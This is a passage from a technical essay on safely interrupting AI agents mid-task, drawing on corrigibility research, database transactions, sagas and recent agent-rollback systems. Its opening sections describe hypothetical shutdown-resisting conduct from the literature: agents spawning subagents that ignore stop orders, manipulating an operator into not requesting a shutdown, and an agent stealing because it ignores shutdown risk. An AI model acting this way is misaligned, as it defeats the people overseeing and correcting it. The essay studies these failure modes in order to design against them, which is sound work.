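where Rᴺ rewards the task and Rˢ is a penalty for failing to shut down. This gives the agent a reason not to create subagents that would ignore a stop order. It gives no reason to avoid double billing, because the penalty is the same whatever the stop leaves behind. Their theorem that such an agent is shutdown instructable assumes that the best policy is cautious. To make the agent tidy, the designer would have to write the harm of each partial state into the shutdown goal.

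Taylor also identifies two failures. First, the agent behaves as if a button press had nothing to do with whether anybody meant to press it, so it will accept foolish bets. Second, the agent cares about what happens if the button jams. If people would then try to destroy it by other means, it has a reason to stop them, perhaps by manipulating them. Carey and Everitt add an example in which a causally indifferent agent manipulates its operator into not requesting a shutdown she would want. The result is worth −0.25 on average, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

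### Agents that ignore how long they will run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different way to remove the motive to resist shutdown. His agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent may prefer one ten-step life to another, but has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step one. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. It acts like someone who is certain that they cannot change their chance of dying at each moment.

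Such a person might still make a will, and a POST agent could likewise prepare for a stop. It evaluates a plan at every possible length, including one where the stop leaves both providers billing. If its preferences count that result as bad, it has a reason to avoid it. The designer can also set how much weight the agent gives each length, so that it behaves as though early stops were rare or common. Thornley contrasts this with Armstrong's indifferent agents, which will make long-term investments even when a shutdown is almost certain to come first.

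This leaves two gaps, however. First, a trajectory ends at shutdown, which Thornley suggests defining as the receipt of a shutdown signal, but the double billing continues for days afterwards. The agent will consider that later harm only if the designer includes it in the value of the final state. Second, because the trajectory ends when the signal arrives, the agent's preferences give it no motive to clean up after that point.

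The other gap is that the agent ignores how its actions affect when it is stopped. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Working carries a 1 per cent chance of an early shutdown, and stealing a 99 per cent chance. Working earns $100 on average and stealing $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not the shutdown comes early. Thornley accepts this drawback and replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it. This reply is less reassuring when the shutdown itself does the damage. A POST agent might choose a slightly cheaper way to start the new billing even if that was almost certain to alarm a manager into stopping the agent while both providers were charging.

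### Performance and human values

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He discusses work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on small grids while choosing at random between run lengths. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins. The POST-trained agent often doesn't, and its loss grows without limit as the designer puts more coins within reach of the longer run. (Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not capture this loss.)

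This is a serious drawback, but it comes from ignoring the length of the run. An agent could take run length into account and still prepare for a stop. Preparation takes extra work, such as renewing two billing settings every day, and is worthwhile when that burden is smaller than the chance of a badly timed stop multiplied by the harm it would do. Thorstad also doubts that the arguments for catastrophic resistance to shutdown are strong enough to justify the tax. That doubt hardly affects the case for preparation, because people stop obedient agents too.

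Carey and Everitt themselves raise a harder objection to caution. Caution and vigilance are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. If designers knew that function, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need to give it instructions. If they have it wrong, the agent may misjudge which stops are harmless, and the power to stop an agent was supposed to protect people from such errors. Carey and Everitt suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects, which don't require knowing precisely what the human values.

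This problem seems manageable for a single task. A firm can know that charging customers twice is bad without a complete account of its values. But it has to decide whose losses count, because U measures value to the human in charge, and double billing hurts customers first. It also has to estimate roughly how bad each potentially harmful halted state would be, unless it can find a way to switch providers without a halfway state.

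## Atomic transactions, and why they fail across independent services

Databases have been able to avoid halfway states since the 1970s. When a bank's program moves 100 from one account to another, it lowers one balance and then raises the other, and a crash between the two changes would make the 100 vanish. The database prevents this by treating the changes as an atomic transaction, a group of operations that takes effect either completely or not at all.

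Atomicity is the first of four properties that Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, named ACID:

- **Atomicity:** all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do, and the user knows which, whatever happens.
- **Consistency:** a transaction that completes leaves the data obeying the database's rules.
- **Isolation:** transactions running at the same time cannot see one another's unfinished changes.
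- **Durability:** once a transaction has completed, no later failure can remove its results.

Atomicity protects against interruption, but it depends on isolation. If another program has already read a balance mid-transaction and approved a loan based on it, restoring the balance does not cancel the loan.

### How one database survives a crash

A disk cannot change two records in the same instant, so the database uses one small write to determine whether the whole transaction counts. Before it changes a record, it adds an entry to a log with the record's old and new values. This entry must reach permanent storage before the changed record does, a rule known as write-ahead logging. After logging all the changes, the database writes a commit record, and from then on the transaction counts as having happened. After a crash, a recovery program reads the log, restores the old values for any transaction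 without a commit record, and makes sure the new values are in place for the rest.

Suppose account A holds 500 and account B holds 200, and the power fails during a transfer of 100 from A to B. For simplicity, assume that each change reaches the disk immediately.

| Last step before the power fails | A and B on disk | What recovery does | A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log "A: 500 to 400" | 500 and 200 | Writes 500 to A, which changes nothing | 500 and 200 |
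| Change A | 400 and 200 | Puts A back to 500 | 500 and 200 |
| Log "B: 200 to 300" | 400 and 200 | Puts both old values back | 500 and 200 |
| Change B | 400 and 300 | Puts both old values back | 500 and 200 |
| Write the commit record | 400 and 300 | Confirms both new values | 400 and 300 |
| Tell the user "done" | 400 and 300 | Confirms both new values | 400 and 300 |

In the fourth row, both balances are already right, but recovery undoes the changes because the log has no commit record. In the fifth row, the transfer stands even though the user never received confirmation. She can query the database to find out definitively whether it committed.

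Real databases keep recent changes in memory before writing them to disk, so after a crash the disk may still hold old values for a committed transfer. Recovery then has to copy the new values from the log. If the power fails during recovery, the program can start again, because setting account A's balance to 500 twice has the same result as setting it once.

The same mechanism handles deliberate stops. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, points out that even a perfect computer would have to abort some transactions because of mistyped data, insufficient funds or an operator's cancellation, and that letting a program abort requires nothing extra once the database can undo the program's work. The assumption that halting is harmless is therefore true inside a single database, where an operator can kill the program at any instant and lose only unfinished work.

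### Two-phase commit

If the accounts are at different banks, each bank's database can make its own change atomic, but one might commit while the other aborts. Two-phase commit prevents this by adding a coordinator, a program that makes one decision for all the participating databases. It works as follows:

1. **Prepare.** The coordinator asks each participant to get ready to commit.
2. **Vote.** A participant that can do its part saves everything it needs either to finish or to undo the work, and votes yes. It also keeps its locks, which stop other transactions from changing the same records. Until it votes yes it may abort on its own, but afterwards it has to wait for the coordinator.
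3. **Decide.** If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes a commit record in its own log. If a vote is no or fails to arrive in time, it decides to abort.
4. **Acknowledge.** The coordinator sends out the decision. The participants carry it out, release their locks and acknowledge. The coordinator repeats the message to any participant that has not replied.

Gray compares this to a wedding. The minister asks each partner in turn, each gives up the right to refuse by saying "I do", and only the minister's declaration marries them. As in a single database, the outcome depends on one write, here the coordinator's commit record.

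*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) explains that if the coordinator fails after every participant has voted yes, the participants cannot tell whether it committed or aborted. Bank A can't safely commit, because the coordinator may have decided to abort, and it can't safely abort, because Bank B may already have received the order to commit. If Bank B has heard nothing either, both banks keep their records locked until somebody repairs the coordinator. If an AI agent were the coordinator, killing it just after the votes would leave both accounts locked.

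Gray and Lamport's remedy, Paxos Commit, replaces the single coordinator with a group that decides by majority. A group of 2F + 1 coordinators keeps working as long as F + 1 of them do, so a group of three can lose one. Three-phase commit instead adds a round of messages before the final decision, but it can give conflicting outcomes if the network splits in two. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a set of notes on computer systems, describes three-phase commit but often prefers ordinary two-phase commit in which each participant is a group of replicated machines. All these schemes require every participant to run the same protocol.

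### Two generals who can never be sure

No protocol can remove all the uncertainty if messages can get lost. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse a puzzle they credit to Gray. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

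General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on.

No cleverer exchange would work. Suppose some exchange does lead both generals to attack, and take the successful case in which the fewest messages arrive. The sender of the last of these messages can't tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, or the sender would attack alone. The exchange would therefore also succeed with one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest. The one exception is an exchange in which both attack even when no message arrives, which neither would do without a plan.

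*Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that under any correct protocol for this problem, neither general ever attacks. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that each further pair of acknowledgements adds another layer of "A knows that B knows", but no number of them completes the series. This holds even if the messenger gets through every time, because he could have failed to.

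Two-phase commit gets around the theorem by requiring only that the banks reach the same outcome, not that they reach it at the same time. A bank that hasn't heard the decision waits, so the banks never disagree, but there is no limit on how long one may have to wait. Stop orders are subject to the same uncertainty. An operator who hears nothing back from a remote agent can't tell whether the order was lost or the agent stopped and its reply was lost.

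### Why an agent's tools don't work like this

Pat Helland had spent much of his career promoting distributed transactions, which span several machines. But in *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007), written while he was at Amazon, he reports that developers of very large applications generally don't use them because they are slow and fragile. A later version of the paper acknowledges that newer systems, such as Google's Spanner, do offer strongly consistent transactions at enormous scale. But Spanner's machines belong to one company, which can make them all run the same protocol. The billing providers, airlines and email services that an agent uses have different owners, so no single company can impose a protocol on all of them.

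Those owners rarely offer outsiders a prepare step. A typical web service has a request for charging a card and perhaps another for refunding it, but none that means "get ready to charge this card and wait for my decision". *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) concludes that software on the agent's side cannot make up for this. Atomic commitment across unrelated services needs support from the services themselves, which ordinary web interfaces and mail servers don't provide. A company has good reason not to provide it, since a customer's crashed agent could then keep the company's records locked.

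The length of agents' tasks is a further obstacle. Gray wrote that the largest banks and airlines of 1981 had about 100 transactions active at a time, each lasting a second or two. An agent may reason for minutes between two steps and work for hours. Gray also warned that deadlocks, in which transactions wait forever for one another's locks, become more frequent with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so making transactions ten times larger would multiply deadlocks by 10,000. When Mohammadi and colleagues ran several agents under one shared lock, each call to a small language model made every other agent wait about 0.7 seconds. For long transactions, Gray suggested holding locks only while making changes, but other programs could then see the unfinished work, so isolation would be lost.

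Agents also choose their steps as they go. A database can partly handle this by locking each record when a program first touches it. With outside services, though, nobody knows in advance which ones the agent will use or when the list is complete. Postponing an action also postpones its result, which is a harder problem. An agent can't upload customer records to an account that doesn't exist yet, and it can't choose a hotel near a venue until the venue has confirmed.

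Some effects can't be undone, no matter what a service offers. Gray divides actions into three classes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can be undone and redone from the log. Real actions, such as dispensing cash or moving an aircraft's wing surfaces, can't be undone.

Gray's rule is to put off real actions until the transaction commits. That works for a cash machine, which hands over the money last. It works less well for an agent that has to email a supplier a question and read the answer before it can continue. The email is a real action because a person may read it at once, but the agent has to send it near the beginning.

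Gray saw that his model "crumbles" when a travel agent arranges a trip. The customer sees the trip as one transaction, but each airline and hotel treats its own booking as a complete transaction. If the customer cancels, the travel agent has to make new transactions to reverse the old ones. Later work developed this idea into the saga, a chain of separately committed steps, each with a compensating action.

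### Drafts, outboxes and branches

The simplest partial remedy is for an agent to prepare everything privately and release it at the end. An unsent email or unpublished web page is harmless if the agent stops, because nobody outside has seen it.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat an agent's whole task as one atomic transaction. Their software sits between the agent and its tools. It changes local files in a separate copy and holds messages and other outgoing requests in an outbox. At the end, it checks the task as a whole, then releases or discards everything. An operator who kills the agent before the release can delete the copy and empty the outbox.

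Chen and colleagues built *Cordon* mainly to catch harmful combinations of steps, for example when an agent reads a secret key in a log file and a summary of that log ends up in a chat message. In 45 such workflows, *Cordon* stopped every harmful effect before release, while defences modelled on existing products stopped 14. A smaller test, closer to the problem of interruption, covered five rollback scenarios. *Cordon* restored the local state in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the work could resume properly in all 15 checks. This guarantee covers only local state. *Cordon* can record a message that the outbox has already released, but it cannot recall it.

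Branches extend the idea from single files to a whole working environment. A branch starts as a copy that shares all its data with the original and stores only what the agent changes, a technique called copy-on-write. *BranchBench* (2026) explains that a long database transaction doesn't do the same job, because leaving it open for hours makes the database keep old versions of its records, and because it offers only one line of work to roll back, while an agent may want to try several alternatives side by side. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) provides operating-system-level branches that can last as long as the agent needs. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) can branch a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent works, while programs are running in it.

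The branch has to include all the systems that depend on each other's state. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a Python program to try out new layouts for a database. If only the database branches, the program keeps out-of-date information about the layout. If only the program branches, experimental changes reach the database that the other branches use. An outside billing provider can be part of the branch only if it offers a test account, which doesn't charge real cards.

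### Holds that reserve first and confirm later

Some businesses do offer something close to a prepare step. Helland calls it a tentative operation, which one party accepts while the other keeps the right to cancel. For example, a warehouse sets aside stock for an order until the buyer confirms or cancels. Card payments often work like this. A hotel authorises a payment to place a hold on money on the guest's card, then captures the payment to take the money. If the hotel never captures it, the hold lapses, often after about a week.

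A hold is safer than a lock when an agent stops, because it expires even if the agent has been killed and can't cancel it. But a hold is a weaker promise than a yes vote in two-phase commit, because the bank or hotel may release it before the agent confirms. If an agent holds a flight and a room, confirms the flight and then finds that the hold on the room has lapsed, the traveller has a flight but no room.

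*Atomix*, by Mohammadi and colleagues, combines staging with compensating actions. It buffers changes that can wait, lets reversible ones go ahead and compensates for them if the task fails, and withholds irreversible ones until the end. When an agent books a trip, the reservations go through at once because the agent needs real answers from the airline and the hotel. The confirmation email waits, and the agent receives only a notice that it is queued.

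*Atomix* was tested on simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of failing. Some calls failed after the action had taken effect but before the agent received the reply, as can happen with an in-flight call. *Atomix* completed 57 per cent of the tasks without duplicates or leftovers. Most alternatives completed between 0 and 7 per cent, although restarting from a checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, at 53 per cent. A separate test involved 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task was later abandoned. *Atomix* sent none of them, replaying from a checkpoint sent 200, and relying on compensating actions sent 400.

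These results are encouraging, with two qualifications. The protection depends on somebody labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails as reversible, 300 of the 500 were sent. The faults also occurred only in the agent's tools, not in *Atomix* itself. The prototype runs as a single process, and the researchers used only small tests of the code to check its protection against duplicates after a crash.

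Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, focuses on crashes in the agent's own software. The system records each outside action before sending it, much like a database's write-ahead log. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, the system marks it as unknown. It doesn't repeat the request blindly, but it may request a receipt from the service if the service supports that. Unlike a database log, the record can't be used to undo actions, and Zhang states that the system does not reverse irreversible effects.

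Such systems are still unusual. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works in their survey.

### What *Agentic Transaction* measured

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) is the most explicit attempt to apply ACID to agents. It redefines each of the four properties for work done by a language model. Under "semantic atomicity", a group of model calls, tool calls, document changes and outside actions takes effect only if all the required steps and checks succeed. Otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for the recoverable effects, which do not include a sent email.

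Their working system is narrower than the definition. It analyses data in cycles. In each cycle, the agent explores the data without changing anything, writes and runs some code, and then checks the result. The check includes a search for errors, a model's review of the work, and an estimate of whether the agent's decisions rest on what it found while exploring. If the result passes, the system adds it to the workspace and the agent's memory. If it fails, the system discards it and tries again, up to twice.

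Sun and colleagues report that their system scored 10.6 percentage points higher than Claude Code on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, when both used the same Qwen model (74.6 against 64.0). With the stronger GLM-5.2 model, the gain was 3.2 points (77.4 against 74.2). Throwing away failed attempts seems to help, since letting failed steps into the workspace and memory lowered the score on the environmental-science tasks from 90.0 to 78.3.

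This gain is in task performance, not recovery from interruption. Nobody stopped the agent partway or crashed its software during the experiments, and the tasks involved no payments or messages. Committing only checked results should leave a cleaner workspace after the agent is killed, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Staging the billing move

These remedies would make it much safer to move the firm to its new billing provider. Suppose the new provider can authorise the first payment without capturing it, and starts monthly billing only after the capture.

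| Step | Staged version | What a stop before the release leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the new account | None; the later steps need a real account | An empty account |
| 2. Copy the records | Prepare and check the file in a sandbox, then upload it | Customer details at a second company, which may already have used them |
| 3. Charge the first payment | Authorise it now and capture it at the release | A pending charge on the customer's card until the hold lapses |
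| 4. Close the old account | Wait for the release | Nothing |
| 5. Email the customers | Save the emails as drafts | Nothing |

The old provider keeps billing as usual during the preparation, so nobody is charged twice if the agent stops then. If the pause is long, the hold may lapse and the copied records may go out of date, so the agent has to check both again before the release.

The release captures the payment, closes the old account and sends the emails. These requests go to three different companies, with no shared commit record. An ordinary program can send them in quick succession, without waiting for a model between requests. If the agent would have taken two hours between starting the new billing and closing the old account, and the program takes ten seconds, a stop at a random moment is 720 times less likely to fall between those two steps.

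But a stop between capturing the payment and closing the old account does as much harm as before, because both providers keep charging customers until somebody notices. The same happens if the old provider's website is down when the program tries to close the account after the capture. The firm can't roll back the captured payment, so it has to either keep trying to close the old account or refund the customer and cancel the new billing.

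## Compensating actions and sagas

Database researchers studied whether to finish or undo a partly completed task long before AI agents existed. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *SAGAS* (1987) addressed transactions that run so long they delay shorter ones. It proposed splitting such a transaction into a saga, a sequence of steps that commit one at a time so that other programs can run between them.

Each step T has a compensating transaction C. For a saga of n steps, the database guarantees one of two outcomes:

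- Every step runs: T1, T2, …, Tn.
- The first j steps run, and then their compensations run in reverse: T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that no hire car is available. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. The car booking needs no compensation, because each step is atomic and a failed step changes nothing. (This doesn't hold for a call still in progress, so somebody has to check its outcome before the cancelling starts.) The saga works in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. In the billing move, closing the new account before refunding the customers would leave no way to refund them.

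Running the compensations is called backward recovery. Forward recovery resumes after the last completed step and continues to Tn. It needs a record of how far the job got, but no compensations if every remaining step will eventually succeed.

Whether to finish the task or undo the completed steps depends partly on why the agent stopped. A crash is no reason to abandon the task, so finishing it is the natural choice. An operator who stops the agent because the request was wrong doesn't want the task finished. A recovery program therefore needs a record of the reason for the stop as well as the list of completed steps.

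### The point of no return

Some steps have no compensation. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues allowed for this in 1990 with "mixed" transactions, which contain both steps that a program can compensate and steps that it can't. *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes compensatable steps from retriable ones, which a program can repeat until they succeed.

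Together these ideas give a safe order for a task: compensatable steps first, then at most one step that might fail and cannot be compensated, then retriable steps. The middle step is the point of no return, like the commit record in a database. If it fails, the program compensates for everything before it; otherwise, the program finishes everything after it.

A saga can have only one step that may fail and can't be compensated. Suppose an agent has to buy a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable concert ticket, and either may sell out. Whichever it buys first, it may fail to get the other and be left with a useless purchase it can't return. To avoid this, the agent would have to make one of the purchases compensatable, for example by placing a hold on the flight.

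The billing move fits the pattern:

| Step | Compensation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the new account | Close it | Compensatable |
| 2. Copy the customer records | Ask the new provider to delete them | Compensatable in part |
| 3. Charge the first payment and start monthly billing | Refund the payment and cancel the billing | Compensatable at a cost |
| 4. Close the old account | None | Point of no return |
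| 5. Email the customers | None, beyond a second email | Retriable |

If the agent sent the emails before step 4 and then had to go back, 10,000 people would have heard about a move that never happened. The agent should also check for anything that could still go wrong before it starts step 4. If the new provider's billing proves faulty after the old account has closed, the firm can't go back, and going forward may not work either.

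Calling a step "retriable" is also a prediction that it will eventually succeed. Some of the 10,000 email addresses will be dead, and retrying won't help, so the firm needs another way to finish the step, such as a letter.

The order of the steps determines whether to undo the completed steps or finish the remaining ones after an interruption, but the states in between can still do harm. For example, both providers bill the same customers between steps 3 and 4.

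### Why a compensation is not an undo

A database can safely restore an old value because isolation has kept other programs from using the record. A saga lacks this protection because each step's results are visible as soon as the step commits.

Suppose an account holds 500 and one step of a saga adds 100. Before the saga fails, somebody withdraws 50, which leaves 550. Restoring the old balance of 500 would erase the withdrawal, so the compensation has to subtract 100 from the current balance, which gives the correct 450. If the withdrawal had been 550, only 50 would remain, and the compensation would either overdraw the account or fail.

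People also react to an action in ways the system doesn't record. If both providers charged a customer, the customer may have missed a rent payment as a result. The refund returns the billing fee, but it doesn't cover the bank's penalty charge or repair the customer's relationship with the landlord.

Compensating often costs money as well. If the new provider keeps $1 of every payment it refunds, repaying the 2,300 customers from a week of double billing costs the firm $2,300. After a mistaken email, the firm can only send a correction, which some people won't read.

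Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes classifying actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable before the agent starts work. The agent would need explicit authorisation for any non-compensable action. Permission for an action would also cover its compensation, so nobody would have to approve a refund separately while customers waited.

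Tallam leaves largely open what to do when several agents' actions interleave. If one agent reserves a block of hotel rooms and a second agent assigns guests to them, cancelling the block to undo the first agent's action leaves the guests without rooms.

### When a compensation fails, or a stop interrupts it

A compensation is itself an action, so it can fail, for example because the customer's card has expired or the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. There is usually no second layer of compensations, so a saga's guarantee holds only if the compensations eventually succeed. In practice, a program retries them for a while and then asks a person to step in.

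*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery layer for agents that reports failures in this way. Its published algorithm stops the rollback at the first compensation that fails and sends the user an error report. That makes sense if the remaining compensations depend on the failed one, as when the firm shouldn't close the new account before the refunds have gone through. But it also leaves unrelated actions in place. A hotel booking that the program could have cancelled for free may stand because it failed to cancel a flight first.

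A stop can also arrive while the compensations are running. For example, while an agent is refunding customers, a manager might see money leaving the firm's account and press the stop button when only some customers have been refunded. The recovery program can continue later only if the log records each compensation as well as each step. If the log contains T1, T2, T3 and C3, the next action is C2. If a refund was still in progress when the agent stopped, repeating it could pay the customer twice, unless the request carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the provider recognise a repeat.

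Reversing a rollback partway through is usually worse than finishing it. To go forward again after C3, the agent would have to charge customers it had just refunded. But an operator still needs a way to halt a rollback, because recovery programs can go wrong too.

### Who compensates for a stopped agent

A killed or crashed agent can't run its own compensating actions, even though its context holds the plan and the booking references. An operator who suspects that an agent has gone wrong will also want to revoke its credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to reach outside services. The billing provider will then reject the agent's refund requests. Leaving the credentials in place for the cleanup would let an agent the operator no longer trusts keep its access to those services.

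Research on software agents addressed this problem before agents were built on language models. According to Perera and colleagues, Unruh and colleagues argued in 2005 that many agent systems can't recover exactly and should aim for an acceptable state instead. Their agents retried and compensated, and passed the problem on if that failed. Developers had to write most of the recovery logic. In 2007 Thangarajah and colleagues proposed giving each of an agent's plans an optional abort method, which the agent runs when it drops the plan. An abort method requires the agent to still be running, so it helps when a task is cancelled but not when the agent is killed.

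One alternative is a separate recovery manager that reads a log. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system like this for groups of agents that plan and book together. For every operation, it saves the inputs, the outputs, the reasoning behind the decision and what the compensation will require, such as a confirmation number or a cancellation policy. This record is meant to allow compensation even when the agent that made the booking is no longer available. Ding and colleagues similarly require that an external commitment remain traceable to the internal record that authorised it.

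The manager can't act on the log without access to the affected systems, so it needs its own credentials. It also has to run somewhere that killing the agent won't stop it. Its credentials can be narrower than the agent's. For example, a billing firm could let it refund payments and cancel billing schedules, but not charge anybody. The operator could then revoke all of the agent's access at once, and the manager could still carry out the compensating actions.

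### A lost deposit

Logs and managers work best inside one organisation. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) consider a task that involves a second one. A user tells an assistant agent to secure a rented flat. The agent may pay a holding deposit and may send only the documents the application requires. It pays the deposit, which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed, and hands the paperwork to the letting agency's agent. That agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the violation and ends the whole process.

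The monitor worked as designed, and the user's data are safe. But the deposit is gone, the application is incomplete, and the user has a generic error message. Bhatia and Neuman point out that a person faced with the same demand could have negotiated, complained to somebody senior, or handed over the documents to save the deposit. The monitor stopped the process without giving the user any of these options.

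Their main proposal concerns the capability token, a digital permission that an agent presents to a service and can pass to other agents. They argue that a token giving authority to incur a cost should also carry the authority and instructions for the remedy, fixed when the token is issued. *SagaLLM* keeps its compensations in the plan, but the letting agency's agent was never part of the user's plan. Only the token passes between the companies, so the other company doesn't receive the remedy unless the token includes it.

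This seems a good partial answer to the problem of revoked credentials, since an issuer could in principle withdraw the agent's right to spend but leave its right to reverse what it has already spent. A token can't act, though, so some running program has to notice the stop and carry out the instructions. Services can check many tokens offline, which makes it hard to tell every agent holding one that the task is over. Bhatia and Neuman say that the dominant token formats have no place for a remedy, and that nobody has settled which company is legally responsible for carrying it out. They argue for this design but haven't built or tested it.

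A remedy would not have saved the deposit either. A token can authorise releasing held money or cancelling a pending charge, but the deposit was forfeit under the letting agency's terms. In this case, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to consult the user before it aborts, with a short summary of what is complete, what it has undone, what is pending and what is irreversible. The user can then choose between losing the money and sharing the data. They admit that the user may be asleep. The process would then have to wait, which is safe only if the flat stays available and the deposit is not lost in the meantime.

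Bhatia and Neuman also object to easy recovery in general. If rollback takes developers almost no effort, they may let the agent guess more often at what the user wants, since asking for confirmation annoys people. Bhatia and Neuman suggest counting every compensation against the agent's reputation, much as airlines record near misses. The increase in guessing is a conjecture, and they say that nobody has measured it in working systems.

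### What SagaLLM and RAC do after a failure

Few agent systems can roll back at all, as Ding and colleagues found, and compensation is only one kind of rollback.

*SagaLLM* follows the 1987 pattern closely. In its worked example, a user wants to travel from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back for at most $5,000. After the user approves a plan, the system makes five bookings: the outbound flight, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and the flight home. If the second hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the first hotel and the outbound flight, subject to each company's fees, and then plans again. A dependency graph records which bookings rely on which others, so in principle the system can keep the unaffected ones.

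Chang and Geng's tests, from March 2025, are more relevant to memory than to compensation. They gave four language models scheduling problems and changed the conditions partway through. In one problem, a driver, Pat, has to collect friends from an airport before a wedding. Pat reaches the airport at 12:40, and a traffic alert arrives at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had Pat setting out for the airport at 1:05. A model that loses track of what has already happened can't be relied on to work out what needs reversing, which is a good reason to keep the log outside the model. However, those models are now old, and the tests involved rearranging schedules, without any real bookings to cancel or fees to pay.

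RAC leaves less to the model. It intercepts each tool call, writes it to a permanent log as pending, and updates the entry when the call succeeds or fails. After a failure it does three things in turn:

1. It retries the call, with growing pauses, if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks the model for another tool that would do the same job, and tries that.
3. It rolls back everything, using the log to work out which actions depended on which, and compensates for the dependent ones first.

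It then updates the agent's context with an account of what happened, so the agent can decide what to do next without having to handle the failure.

To roll back "book flight", RAC must pair it with its compensating action, "cancel flight", and pass that action the confirmation number from the booking. A developer can supply these pairs, or the maker of a tool can add them to the tool's description. If neither has done so, RAC prompts the model for them. According to Perera and colleagues, *SagaLLM* always depends on the model to find the compensations and their inputs, and to write the code that runs the plan.

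### How often side effects remained

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with *SagaLLM*, a plain agent, and an agent given instructions for recovering. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first set of tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. An agent succeeded if it completed the task or backed out without leaving side effects.

| | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
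|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecoms | 45% | 100% | 99% |

The paper does not count leftover side effects separately. The failures give a rough upper limit, which for RAC is 3 per cent of airline tasks, none of the retail tasks and 1 per cent of telecoms tasks. Some of these failures may have been of other kinds, since certain tasks had extra requirements. The telecoms scores are close, but RAC completed 99 per cent of those tasks while *SagaLLM* completed 2 per cent, and nearly all of *SagaLLM*'s perfect score came from backing out.

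The second set came from REALM-Bench, a collection of planning and scheduling problems. Perera and colleagues added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. They ran each problem three times per system, then repeated the runs with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The table gives the successes out of three, with Gemini first and GPT-5.4 second.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
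|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight task is closest to an interrupted job because the agent must reverse actions that had succeeded. RAC completed it twice with the weaker model and never with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucination, where the model makes things up. It is hard to conclude much from three runs per condition, but using a stronger model clearly didn't make rollback reliable here.

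RAC's advantage in efficiency is clearer. On one standard REALM-Bench problem that both systems solved every time, *SagaLLM* took 646 seconds and RAC took 15. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on the permanent breakdown task, *SagaLLM* replanned ten times and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. Each compensation might have carried a fee if the bookings had been real.

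Two things weaken the comparison. *SagaLLM*'s published code didn't work for Perera and colleagues, so they tested a version they had repaired themselves. Their paper also gives conflicting scores for RAC with Gemini on one standard problem, three out of three in one place and one out of three in another. In all these tests, the failures came from tools and nobody ordered the agent to stop, so the tests don't establish that RAC would clean up after a stop order or after its own process had died.

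### Undoing repairs to a cloud system

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach for agents that repair faults in cloud systems. One agent makes the repairs and a separate undo agent reverses them. The undo agent keeps a stack of the actions and the state before each one, and works back through it from the top without reasoning about what to do. This is closer to a true undo than to compensation, because the cloud platform stores a description of how each part should be set up and can return to an earlier one.

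The repairing agent works in batches of at most 20 commands, and no other agent may change the system during a batch. Before and after each batch, *STRATUS* calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score has worsened, the undo agent reverses the whole batch.

Using GPT-4o, *STRATUS* solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed attempts before retrying. When Chen and colleagues let it retry without undoing them, it solved 3, and with no retries it solved 2. Failed repairs evidently left the system in a state that made the next attempt harder.

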